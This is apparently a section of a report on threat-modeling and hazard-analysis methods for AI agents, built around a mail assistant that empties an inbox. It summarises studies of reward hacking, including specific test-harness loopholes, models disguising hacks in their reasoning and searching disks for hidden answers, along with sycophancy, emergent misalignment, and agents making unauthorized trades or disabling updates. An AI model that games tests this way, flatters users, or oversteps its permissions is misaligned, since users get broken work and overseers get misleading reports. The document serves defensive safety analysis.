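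### The missing attacker

Suppose the user tells the mail assistant to keep the inbox empty. The assistant has permission to delete mail, so it follows the instruction by deleting each new message, including those the user hasn't read.

STRIDE has trouble with this failure for the following reasons:

1. A STRIDE prompt needs an element of the diagram, a security property that could fail there, and someone who makes it fail. The table of pairs supplies the element and the property, and the analyst imagines the intruder.
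2. Most of the properties depend on permissions. Tampering, for example, means changing data without the right to.
3. A goal-level failure can consist entirely of permitted actions by parts that work as their developers built them.
4. An analyst can therefore examine every pair, correctly find no violation, and still miss the failure.

The analyst may not even have the right pair to examine. The mail assistant's diagram shows a flow from the mailbox to the agent but none back, so it does not show that the agent can delete anything. Adding that flow raises the number of pairs from 49 to 52. It may also help more than any of the categories, because it could prompt someone to ask why the agent needs to delete mail.

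| Category | What the analyst would probably consider | How this relates to the deleted mail |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as the user and orders deletions | It doesn't, because the real user gave the order |
| Tampering | An intruder changes or deletes stored mail | The damage is the same, but the agent had the right to delete |
| Repudiation | Nobody can prove who deleted a message | A log would help the user find out what happened, but only afterwards |
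| Information disclosure | A stranger reads the mail | It doesn't, because nobody saw anything |
| Denial of service | An attacker floods the mailbox or takes the server down | The user can't read the messages, though the service is running |
| Elevation of privilege | A stranger gains the agent's access rights | The agent used only its own rights, but a reviewer might ask whether it needs them all |

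Denial of service is the closest match because its definition concerns what users can do, regardless of who is responsible. An analyst who wrote "mailbox, denial of service: the user loses mail" would have the right component and consequence. But the entry would not include a cause, so it would fail the test of naming the component, cause and consequence before the event. It could still lead the team to keep backups, which would save the mail.

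Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat allows for accidents, but an analyst who also considers those would probably think of a software bug or a failed disk, not of an agent doing what its user asked.

### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for measurable results, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward. Reward hacking occurs when the model earns the reward without doing the intended task. It is easy to study in coding agents because developers usually reward them for passing automated tests.

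Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four small open-weight models on hard programming problems. The program that ran the tests had three known loopholes. A submission could shut the program down with a success signal before it recorded any failures, return an object that counts as equal to everything, or include a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed. The researchers also built a strict evaluator without these loopholes, which they used only to check the results. They counted a submission as a confirmed hack under this rule:

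confirmed hack = contains loophole code AND passes the leaky tests AND fails the strict evaluator

All three conditions matter. A submission might contain loophole code that never runs, or it might fail the strict evaluator for an unrelated reason.

In one version of the experiment, the models' instructions described the loopholes. As training went on, more submissions passed the leaky tests, while the share that passed the strict evaluator stayed near zero. Prohibiting hacking in the instructions delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. In another version, the models learned about the loopholes only from documents in an earlier stage of training, and all four still began to use them. Two models hid or disguised the hack in their written reasoning about 30% of the time, and the other two did so nearly every time.

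Hu and colleagues deliberately supplied both the loopholes and the knowledge of them, so their experiment shows how reward hacking can develop but doesn't measure how common it is in commercial models. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested nine existing coding models on 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, including the Linux kernel. Each model tried each task three times. Gui blocked the network, made the files read-only and removed every later version of the code, so there was no answer to find.

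Nearly every model looked for one anyway. The models usually tried to solve the problem honestly first. When that stalled, they searched the project's history for the official fix, then the raw storage beneath that history, and finally the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Some searches included the folder where the system keeps secrets. Gui did not count it as cheating when a model routinely browsed the project's history or recalled code from its training. Attempts to cheat were rare on easy problems. Gui chose tasks hard enough to trigger this behavior, so it is probably less frequent in everyday work.

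An analyst using STRIDE on a coding agent could well list "the agent reads credentials on the developer's computer" under information disclosure. The analyst would probably give prompt injection as the cause, and the team would filter hostile text. That filter would not have stopped the models in Gui's tests, which searched places they had no reason to look simply because the problem was hard.

A third measurement needs no list of known tricks. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an entire operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that check each feature separately, but not the tests that combine the same features as a real user would. The measure of reward hacking is the difference between the two pass rates:

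gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap persisted and was larger for smaller models. The gap probably includes some ordinary bugs, since an agent can fail to combine features properly without exploiting the tests. Whether a failure comes from a bug or from exploiting the tests may not matter much to a customer whose software doesn't work, but it matters to a developer choosing a remedy, because a more capable model may make fewer mistakes and still exploit a bad test.

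### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreement with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. It can arise when developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic answers made people less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right. Participants still rated these answers higher in quality, so a developer who relies on user ratings could make sycophancy worse while believing that the product is improving.

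Training on human ratings can also make errors harder to notice. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which this training made a model's incorrect answers more convincing without improving its accuracy.

If a user asks the mail assistant whether an angry reply to a colleague is fair, a sycophantic assistant will say yes. It needs only permission to answer questions. STRIDE would class an altered answer as tampering, but this one reaches the user exactly as the model wrote it.

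### Misalignment from narrow training

Training a model on one narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

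When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the broad misalignment did not appear, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. The effect depended on a pattern shared by the original examples, in which the assistant quietly harmed its user. A reviewer checking the training data one example at a time would find flawed programs and might reasonably expect a model that writes flawed programs.

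If a team adds training data to its diagram, the method will pair it with tampering, which should lead the team to consider an attacker who plants bad examples. But a developer could also collect insecure code by accident, which would not be tampering.

### Failures that spread between agents

Hu and colleagues also tested whether reward hacking spreads from one agent to another. They gave a second model reference code taken from the passing submissions of a model that had learned to hack. The second model had not gone through the hacking training, and it could not copy an answer because the reference code came from other tasks. The researchers measured how many of the second model's own submissions were confirmed hacks. The table shows results for five of the fourteen models they tested, when the reference code came from a small model that used the configuration-file loophole.

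| Model that received the code | 3 references | 5 references | 10 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Most of the open-weight models stayed near zero, possibly because they could not recognize or reproduce the trick. That explanation is less plausible for GPT-5.5, which is a strong coder. Hacks that shut down the test program spread less than configuration-file hacks. The researchers suggest this is because a configuration file looks like a reusable part of the test setup, while a command to quit looks unrelated to the task.

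In longer chains, each model received code only from the one before it, so the original hacking model influenced only the first step. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. On hard tasks, hacking persisted in several chains, and in one it increased, and the comments justifying the hack became more frequent and more persuasive.

A rough calculation with quantities from the researchers' analysis shows why difficulty matters. Let x be the share of hacks among the passing submissions in one round, and let k be the number of references each model receives. Let θ be the probability that a model writes a hack after seeing exactly one, and u the probability that it succeeds when it sees none. If hacks are rare, a model sees one with a probability of about kx. About kxθ of all attempts are then hacks, compared with about u successes of the ordinary kind, so the share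 in the next round is:

next x ≈ (kθ / u) × x

Hacking spreads if kθ/u is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Suppose k is 5 and θ is 10%. If models solve 80% of the tasks honestly, kθ/u is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, and hacks become rarer every round. If they solve only 40%, it is 1.25, and the share of hacks initially grows by a quarter each round. The agents are the same in both cases, so a team that examined each agent separately could not tell whether hacking would spread.

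A data flow diagram would show the code passing from one agent to the next, and an analyst using STRIDE would ask whether anyone could alter it on the way, but in these experiments the code arrived intact. The harm can also reach agents that never adopt the trick. A coordinating agent could favor the hacking agents when it assigned work. Code review, by the coder or by a separate agent, reduced the number of hacks that got through, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

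### What researchers anticipated

Researchers described some of these failures in general terms well before they appeared in language models. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess and therefore disables its own vision. They reasoned from the difference between what a designer wants and what the designer rewards, without using a diagram or a list of security properties. Coding agents exploit the same difference when they pass tests without solving the problem.

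This is some evidence that people can anticipate goal-level failures, but it would score low as a threat model because the robot example names no component of a real coding agent and no loophole in a real test program. Researchers have also imagined many failures that have not happened, and it is easy to remember only the ones that did. The record of prediction is also mixed, since Betley and colleagues called their own result surprising. Still, asking how a system could earn its reward without doing its job is more useful for finding these failures than any of the six STRIDE categories.

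### What the catalogs tell an analyst

Several newer frameworks include entries for misaligned agents. Like entries for attacks, these can point an analyst to a component and a cause, or only provide a name for the failure after it happens.

Some adaptations of STRIDE cover only attacks. *ASTRIDE* (2025), an automated tool for agents, adds a seventh category called "AI Agent-Specific Attacks." Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz reinterpret elevation of privilege as jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to break its rules. Novack's *Agentic AI Security* (2025) goes beyond attacks by adding the categories "Lack of Accountability" and "Misunderstanding," and places 7 of 25 threats from OWASP's documents in them. "Misunderstanding" includes mistakes caused by missing context, which don't require an attacker. But Novack was sorting threats that OWASP had already described, so the result doesn't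 show that the new categories would help anyone find others.

Huang criticizes older frameworks for overlooking agents whose goals diverge from their intended purpose. MAESTRO, the framework Huang proposes instead, has an entry called "Goal Misalignment Cascades," in which one agent's misaligned goal spreads to others. The entry gives data poisoning as an example cause, which involves an attacker, as does the related entry on goal manipulation. An analyst who followed both entries could conclude that protecting the training data is enough to prevent misaligned goals.

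Using MAESTRO can still lead a good analyst to a failure with no attacker. Under MAESTRO's top layer, Bishop Fox describes an AI travel agent that must buy the cheapest flight and books one for the wrong year because later dates cost less. It suggests a spending limit and a requirement to state the year. But none of the common threats it lists for that layer involves an agent misreading an honest request, so the example seems to have come from the analyst.

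Josh Beck, a security architect at the software company SAS, suggests representing the cascade entry on the diagram by marking where agents exchange goals, much as analysts mark trust boundaries. In Beck's example, a coding agent drifts toward writing only video games and persuades a mail and calendar agent to schedule gaming activities, though neither agent is malicious. The marks would show a team where to check or block such exchanges. They might not have been enough in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, where hacking spread through written plans but also through code and shared memory, which few people would label as goals.

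One of OWASP's two relevant entries is "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors," in its guide to threats against agents. OWASP defines these behaviors in one place as arising "without direct malicious input" and in another as occurring when attackers exploit a weakness. The examples mostly fit the first definition. In one, a trading agent makes unauthorized trades to meet its profit targets. OWASP tells analysts to consider the entry if the agent determines its own steps toward a goal, as the mail assistant does. An analyst who compared an empty inbox to the trading agent's profit target might then realize that the assistant could delete mail.

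The same guide handles the drifting note about Tuesday's meeting even better. It includes a question about whether the agent relies on stored memory, and explains that an agent can reinforce its own false information by recalling it. This identifies both the component and the cause, even though the heading calls these failures "attacks" and its scenarios involve attackers.

The shorter OWASP list for agents ends with "Rogue Agents," which OWASP (2025) associates with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action." *Agentic Security*, a presentation by a co-leader of the list (Sotiropoulos, 2026), gives three causes: repeated injections, behavioral drift and compromised components. Injections are attacks, and compromised components usually result from attacks. Only drift clearly needs no attacker, but the term describes a change in behavior without explaining its cause.

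Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to consider failures without malicious intent. It lists three patterns, all of them errors by the user: overestimating the system, using it for something its designers did not intend, and accepting its mistakes. Elsewhere, the guidance includes a more promising question about what actions the system should never take. A team might answer that the mail assistant must never delete a message the user hasn't read. The team would then have identified the failure by its consequence, without knowing why an agent would cause it.

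The clearest example comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which describe an agent that is told to maximize a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. This is specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the wording of an objective but defeats its purpose. But the agencies' longer scenario about risky behavior begins with a malicious insider, who asks an agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs.

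| Entry | Cause it suggests | Where it directs the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO, goal misalignment cascades | Data poisoning | Connections between agents |
| OWASP guide, misaligned and deceptive behaviors | An attacker in one definition, none in the other | Agents that plan their own steps |
| OWASP list, rogue agents | Injections, drift or compromised components | An agent's behavior over time |
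| Microsoft, accidental misuse | Mistakes by users | The way people use the output |
| Australian Signals Directorate, specification gaming | An objective with a loophole | The objective itself |

The uptime example suggests writing down every target an agent has and listing the easiest ways to meet each one. For example, an agent could empty an inbox by answering the mail, archiving it, deleting it, blocking the senders or forwarding everything to someone else. Four of the five could harm the user, and it takes about a minute to think of them. This exercise works less well for objectives that nobody wrote down, such as whatever GPT-4o learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code.

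### Treating the model as an untrusted insider

Security specialists have a good answer to the objection that some failures have no attacker. An agent can do harm only through the actions available to it, so a team can treat the model as an insider who might misuse any permission, and limit its permissions without knowing whether the cause would be an attack, a badly worded request or a flaw in training. Sotiropoulos recommends treating unusual behavior by agents like an insider threat.

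Treating the agent itself as a potential attacker also fixes much of the problem with STRIDE. The team draws a trust boundary around the agent, so the flow to the mailbox now crosses it. Considering tampering with the mailbox then leads to the threat "the agent deletes mail that the user needs." If the team still missed that threat, the omission would be its own. Part of STRIDE's apparent blind spot therefore comes from the habit of assuming that a system's own components act in the user's interest.

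Limits on permissions can work even when developers disagree about what causes a failure. The sandbox held whether Gui's models searched for answers because they had learned to in leaky training environments, as Gui believes, or for some other reason. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents as few privileges as possible, keeping a way to undo their actions, and requiring human approval before they delete critical records. The mail assistant could move messages to a trash folder, but only the user could empty it.

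This would save the unread mail if the user looks in the folder, but someone who never knew a message had arrived has no reason to look. The team could remove the assistant's permission to move messages, but then the assistant could not tidy the inbox. The team could also have the assistant ask the user to approve every change, but a user who has to check each message gains little from having an assistant.

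Permissions are a poor defense when the harmful action and the useful one are technically the same. Archiving a difficult letter uses the same command as archiving a newsletter, and flattering a user takes the same permission as giving an honest answer. *Rogue agents*, a lesson by the security company Snyk, describes how the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty update activated old code on one server. No outsider was involved, and every trade was valid and authorized.

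Snyk proposes a written specification of what each agent is supposed to do, which other software enforces while the agent runs. For the mail assistant, it might state that the agent archives only messages the user has opened. The developers could write this rule without foreseeing the archived letters, since it describes correct behavior rather than a particular failure. But a specification covers only behavior that they can define precisely, so a rule against flattery is harder to enforce than one against archiving unopened mail. Snyk also acknowledges that such specifications are an emerging practice.

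Treating the model as an insider also does not address the causes in training. If developers reward a coding model for passing tests that it can cheat, each company that uses the model has to contain the same behavior separately. The developers could close the loophole once, but someone has to find it first. A threat model of the finished product usually does not include the reward. Even if the developers drew their training process as a data flow diagram, the entry "test program, tampering" would be more likely to make them consider an intruder who changes the tests than a model that passes them without solving the problem.

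Comparing an AI system to a human insider can also narrow the search for failures. Analysts who imagine a disloyal employee will probably think of theft and sabotage, but may not think of an assistant that agrees too readily or clears more of an inbox than the user wanted. Hazard analysis methods such as STPA instead start from a loss, like a user never seeing an important letter, and work back to its possible causes, whether or not anyone intended it.

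## Hazard analysis methods that do not assume an attacker

Safety engineers use hazard analysis on brakes, medical devices and hospital routines. It should also suit failures such as a mail assistant deleting unread messages because its user asked for an empty inbox. Researchers have applied two such methods to AI. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines the parts of a system, or the steps of a process, one at a time. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines the commands that people and machines give one another.

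### FMEA, one function at a time

An FMEA is a table, and Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, describe how to fill it in. The analyst lists what each component or step is supposed to do, then the ways it could go wrong, which are its failure modes. For each failure mode, the analyst writes down the effect, the cause and any control that might catch it. The analyst then rates from 1 to 10 how severe the effect is, how often the cause is likely to occur and how hard the failure is to detect. The product of the three ratings is the risk priority number:

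risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

One row for the mail assistant could look like this, with ratings that are only illustrative:

| Column | Entry | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The agent keeps the inbox tidy | |
| Failure mode | It removes messages the user still needs | |
| Effect | The user misses a deadline | Severity 8 |
| Cause | The agent takes "keep the inbox empty" literally | Occurrence 4 |
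| Control | The user notices that a message is missing | Detection 9 |
| Risk priority number | 8 × 4 × 9 | 288 |

This row involves no attacker and lists the component, the cause and the consequence. An analyst could plausibly have written it in advance. Rismani and colleagues considered whether each function could fail completely, work only partly, go too far or have unintended results. Asking how tidying an inbox could go too far leads fairly directly to emptying it. But an analyst who started from the agent as a component, instead of from its functions, might think only of crashes and outages.

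The multiplication is harder to defend. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, point out that the ratings only rank failures. An 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings also produce only 120 different scores, so very different failures can share one. If the assistant often files newsletters in the wrong folder, with ratings of 4, 8 and 9, that failure scores 288, the same as the deleted mail. One-point changes also have unequal effects. Raising the severity of the deleted mail from 8 to 9 adds 36 points, while raising its occurrence from 4 to 5 adds 72.

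### Two hospital teams

Shebl and colleagues also checked whether FMEA finds the right failures. In 2009, two multidisciplinary teams from different hospitals in the same English health service trust analyzed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists, an overlap of 17/83, or 20%. The threat lists overlapped more than this at both of the automotive companies that Tuma and colleagues studied. The capture-recapture formula gives about 147 failures in total, of which 64 are on neither list.

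The researchers then compared the teams' findings with 22 incidents that staff had reported between January 2006 and January 2009. The teams had identified the type of failure in 13 of them (59%). Of the other nine, seven were missed doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route, such as a tablet instead of an injection. The incidents had happened before the teams met, so this did not test prediction. If anything, that makes the result worse, because missed doses were the most commonly reported problem in the teams' own hospitals.

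A missed dose is also an easy failure to describe, since it is a step that doesn't happen. FMEA prompts analysts to consider the complete loss of a function, so the teams overlooked a failure that the method covers. A consultant who reviewed the results found other omissions, including the failure to check for allergies. Shebl and colleagues conclude that teams probably need sources of information beyond their own experience.

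The ratings did not match the incident reports well either. The teams expected most of the failures to recur at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents expected them to recur about once a year. The teams may still have been more accurate, because staff don't report every incident.

### STPA, worked through on the delete command

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use STPA on real projects. The method treats accidents as control problems, in which someone or something gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances or fails to give one that is needed. Such accidents can happen even when every component works correctly. The causes listed in *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) include human error, faulty software, flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems.

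The first of the four steps is to name the losses, which are outcomes the people affected would find unacceptable, and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. Two losses for the mail assistant are that the user misses something important and that the user loses money. One hazard is that a message the user needs is no longer where the user will look for it. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, in this case that such messages must stay where the user will see them.

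The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who can command what and which information comes back. The user gives requests to the agent. The agent can send, archive or delete messages and save notes. The mailbox returns messages to the agent, and the agent reports to the user. The assistant's data flow diagram had no arrow for deletion, which was easy to overlook because deleting a message doesn't seem to send data anywhere. An analyst drawing a control structure is less likely to omit deletion, because they have to list every command the agent can give.

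In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each command could be unsafe. The command could be missing, cause harm when given, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or last for the wrong duration (Mylius, 2025, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*).

| The delete command is | Example | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A fake invoice stays in the inbox after the user asked the agent to remove scams | The user pays it |
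| Given when it is unsafe | The agent deletes a letter the user hasn't read | The user misses a deadline |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent deletes a message before saving the contract attached to it | The user loses the contract |
| Continued for the wrong duration | A clean-up of old newsletters goes on after the last one is gone and starts on new mail | The user misses an invitation |

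Using hazard analysis, an analyst can identify the risk that an agent will empty an inbox and leave a letter unread, without imagining an intruder. A team using STRIDE would first have to treat its own agent as a possible attacker.

The fourth step is to work out why the unsafe command might occur. For the unread letter, the scenarios could include these:

- The agent treats an empty inbox as the goal, and deleting everything is the quickest way to get there.
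- The agent assumes that the user has read any message more than a day old.
- The agent reports only how many messages remain, so the user sees a zero and has no reason to correct it.
- A stranger's message contains an order to delete the others.

Only the last scenario has an attacker. The same constraint, that the agent must not delete unread mail, protects the user in all four.

The assistant has five commands if the user's request counts as one, so the third step produces only 20 questions, compared with STRIDE's 49 pairs. But each question can have many answers. Deleting a message is usually harmless, and the method doesn't list the circumstances in which it isn't. An analyst who doesn't think of "unread" as one of them will miss the emptied inbox, even though one of the questions covers harmful deletions.

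### FMEA and STPA on the same systems

Most claims that STPA finds more than older methods rest on case studies, but at least one controlled experiment has compared them. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups. The groups looked for software safety requirements in three systems: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. Each group used STPA on one system, FMEA on another, and fault tree analysis on the third. A fault tree works down from a failure to the events that could cause it.

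| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row recall, but they divided the number of requirements from each technique by the total from all three, so the shares add up to 100%. They had no separate list of requirements that the students should have found, so the measure shows which technique produced the most requirements, not how complete any technique's list was. STPA produced 36% more requirements than FMEA, but it also took longer, so it produced only about 10% more per minute.

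Case studies comparing STPA with other methods have reached different conclusions. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe one in which Leveson, who developed STPA, and colleagues applied it to an aircraft's wheel brakes. They found hazards involving software, people and operations that a standard aviation safety process had omitted, even though that process includes FMEA and fault trees. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2019), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues studied a system that helps cars avoid forward collisions. They compared a new FMEA with an STPA from an earlier study and concluded that the two methods gave similar results.

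Rismani and colleagues compared the methods on an AI product that generates images from text. They interviewed 8 people who develop or evaluate such models and held workshops with 15 artists. One researcher then led all the analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, and three others gave feedback.

| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe commands from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
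| Combining the image model with safety filters | 14 | 16 |
| An artist's use of the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals are probably a coincidence, since the researchers did not try to make the lists complete. Both methods revealed a problem that the researchers had not seen discussed before: a filter meant to remove text in other languages could also remove new English words or words that only certain social groups use. The product might then fail to understand artists from those groups.

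STPA also found failures between teams. In one, the team responsible for ethical requirements sends them too late for the product team to build the filters. In another, the product team adjusts the image model without ever seeing what the output filter blocks. Each team's own work could look fine in an FMEA. But the same person led both analyses, so ideas from one may have influenced the other. A different analyst might have thought of late requirements while using FMEA.

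### STPA applied to medical AI and agents

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to a system that warns doctors about sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin pump, and the use of image generators for storyboards. The lead researcher did the analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. In one scenario for the sepsis system, a doctor misunderstands an alarm and orders the wrong test. A model that is accurate enough can still contribute to a wrong diagnosis in this way, and an audit of the model alone could miss the problem because the harm also depends on how the doctor reads the alarm.

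The researchers found one type of scenario in their cases that STPA does not usually consider, in which retraining or wider use causes a system's capabilities to change faster than its safeguards. They did not apply another method to the same three systems, so the study shows what STPA can find but not whether it finds more than the alternatives.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent very similar to the mail assistant. The agent reads a user's calendar, moves conflicting appointments and emails the people affected. In the paper's example, the user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells a colleague why. Nobody attacked the agent, and it had permission to read the calendar and send mail.

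The researchers first asked what each person affected by the agent values. The user values privacy and colleagues value timely news, so leaking private information and sending a notice late both count as losses. They derived two requirements from these losses. A notice must leave out private details unless the user approves them, and everyone invited must get a notice promptly. They then turned the requirements into precise rules that separate software could enforce each time the agent uses a tool.

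A program that searched a simplified model of the system quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them. The search covered only sequences of limited length, and the researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a real agent. Their adaptation of STPA goes straight from losses to harmful behavior, without a control structure or the four ways a command can be unsafe. Because the embarrassing email was their starting example, the study shows more about preventing a known failure than about finding an unknown one.

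The broadest of these analyses concerns an AI developer that lets a coding agent change its own software. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, reconstructed a typical company from public documents. They chose STPA and two related methods over FMEA because FMEA lists the failures of individual components. One of the related methods is for finding gaps in a written plan for running a system, and the other, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), is for finding harm that builds up through ordinary variation in people's work.

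The analysis of published safety policies found a named authority that could expand an agent's use but none that could reduce it. STPA identified a scenario in which the safety team shuts an agent down too late because approval takes time or a warning waits in a queue. FRAM suggested that safeguards could weaken together over several months as staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, and review more code with the same number of people. Each decision is reasonable but reduces the margin for error.

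Another FRAM pattern resembles the drifting note about Tuesday's meeting. The agent writes code and tests, the company accepts them, and the agent later reads them as background for its next task. Any consistent bias in the agent gradually enters the tests that are supposed to catch it.

Carlucci and colleagues argue that testing the model alone would not have revealed these problems, which seems right, since most of them concern the company rather than the model. But the researchers had no access to a real company's records and did not confirm that any of the problems occur in practice. FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it is poorly suited to analyzing an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

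### Losses, learned goals and boundaries

STPA can only find harms that result in a loss the analyst has listed. Suppose the analyst lists missed messages, lost money and leaked secrets as the losses for the mail assistant. If the assistant tells its user that an angry letter to a colleague is fair, none of those losses can result. If the analyst adds "the user damages a relationship" to the list, the user's decision to send the letter counts as an unsafe command, with the assistant's flattery as one possible cause.

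Analysts can lengthen the list of losses by asking what each affected person values, as Doshi and colleagues did. For the storyboards, Rismani and colleagues included losses of creativity and diversity, which a traditional safety analysis would probably have left out. Listing losses should still be easier than listing attacks, because techniques for stealing mail change much more than people's reasons for wanting it.

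A model's learned goals are hard to analyze in the fourth step, when the analyst considers how the controller makes decisions. Engineers can read the program that opens a train's doors, but nobody wrote the rule by which a language model decides to delete a letter. In the medical and storyboard studies, Rismani and colleagues found that developers had little insight into what their models had learned. An analyst can still identify the unsafe deletion, because the third step covers only the command and its circumstances. But the analyst can only guess whether the agent learned to prefer a low unread count or misunderstood the request, and a team that wants to correct the training needs to know which is true.

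The analyst can get closer to the cause by treating training as a control process too. The program that tests a coding model's work is then a controller, and the reward is its command. As an ordinary part of STPA, the analyst asks how this command could be unsafe. One answer is that the program could reward a solution that passes the tests without doing the job, which is reward hacking.

This works only if the system's boundary includes training. If the analyst draws the boundary around the user, the agent and the mailbox, the analysis will not examine the reward. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes DeepSTPA, an extension that also covers the development process and the inner functions of the learned component. In the paper's own comparison, DeepSTPA found hazards that ordinary STPA did not, but it was more complex and took longer. A company that buys its model from someone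 else may not know enough about the training to attempt this.

Analysts may also leave their own tools outside the boundary of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a hazard analysis tool that uses a language model and finds hazards such as a report released with known errors.

Two analysts who draw different boundaries will probably list different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues accept this and describe their findings as "one defensible application" of each method. Rismani and colleagues recommend having several people analyze the same system and comparing their lists. None of these STPA studies measured how much independent analysts agree, so it is unknown whether analysts using STPA would agree more than the two hospital teams that used FMEA.

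### Checks against incidents

No published study seems to compare a dated hazard analysis of an AI system with the incidents that followed. In their study of image generators, Rismani and colleagues instead compared their findings with published research, and noted that predictions of failures that haven't happened yet are hard to validate.

Mylius describes the nearest thing to such a check, a pilot project at Google on the reliability of its services. Two engineers worked part-time on an STPA for five months and found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents." This is encouraging, especially given how little time it took, but the engineers judged this after the incidents, when it is easy to see which defects mattered. The project also didn't test how STPA handles learned behavior.

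Incident reports suggest that STPA directs analysts to look where failures occur. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examines 22 reports of incidents involving AI agents. In 20 of them, the agent's environment allowed an action outside the agent's approved scope to take effect. STPA's control structure shows what each agent can do, which gives analysts a reason to look for gaps between that and what the agent is approved to do. But Bouke did not compare the incidents with any earlier analysis, and an analyst with the right diagram could still have overlooked the gap.

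The analysis by Carlucci and colleagues dates from June 2026, so researchers could use it for a stricter test by comparing it with later incidents at AI developers. They would have to choose carefully which entries to score. One of its eight hazards, that safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy, would fit almost any serious incident. An entry such as "The safety team shuts the agent down too late" is better suited to scoring because it is specific enough that an incident could fail to match it.

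## Threat modeling done by language models

The students who applied STRIDE to a publishing system seemed overwhelmed by the number of prompts, and most teams missed more than half of the threats in the catalog they were using. A computer program can work through a long list of prompts without getting tired, so several groups have built tools in which a language model does most of the threat modeling. Researchers have tested some of these tools and reached very different conclusions. They used models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, so the results may understate what the best models of late 2026 can do.

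### From diagram to threat list

ThreMoLIA is a fairly typical tool, which researchers at Blekinge Institute of Technology in Sweden are developing with the telecom company Ericsson. Jedrzejewski and colleagues designed it for applications that contain a language model. For the mail assistant, it would work roughly like this:

1. The tool collects documents about the system, such as the data flow diagram, the requirements and any earlier threat models.
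2. It searches a database of documents and threat catalogs for relevant passages. To do this, a program converts the passages and the request into numbers, as sentence transformers do, and picks the closest matches. A description of an agent that reads strangers' mail would probably bring up the OWASP entry on prompt injection.
3. It builds a prompt from fixed instructions on threat modeling, the user's request, the diagram and the passages it found.
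4. The language model writes a list of threats and countermeasures.
5. A checking pass tests whether the list has the right format and removes threats that the model seems to have made up.

The original design also includes checks on how the list of threats changes when the input changes. For example, if someone deletes the agent's memory from the diagram, threats to the memory should disappear and threats to the mail server should stay. These checks can catch erratic output, but they can't catch a threat that is missing from the list both before and after the change.

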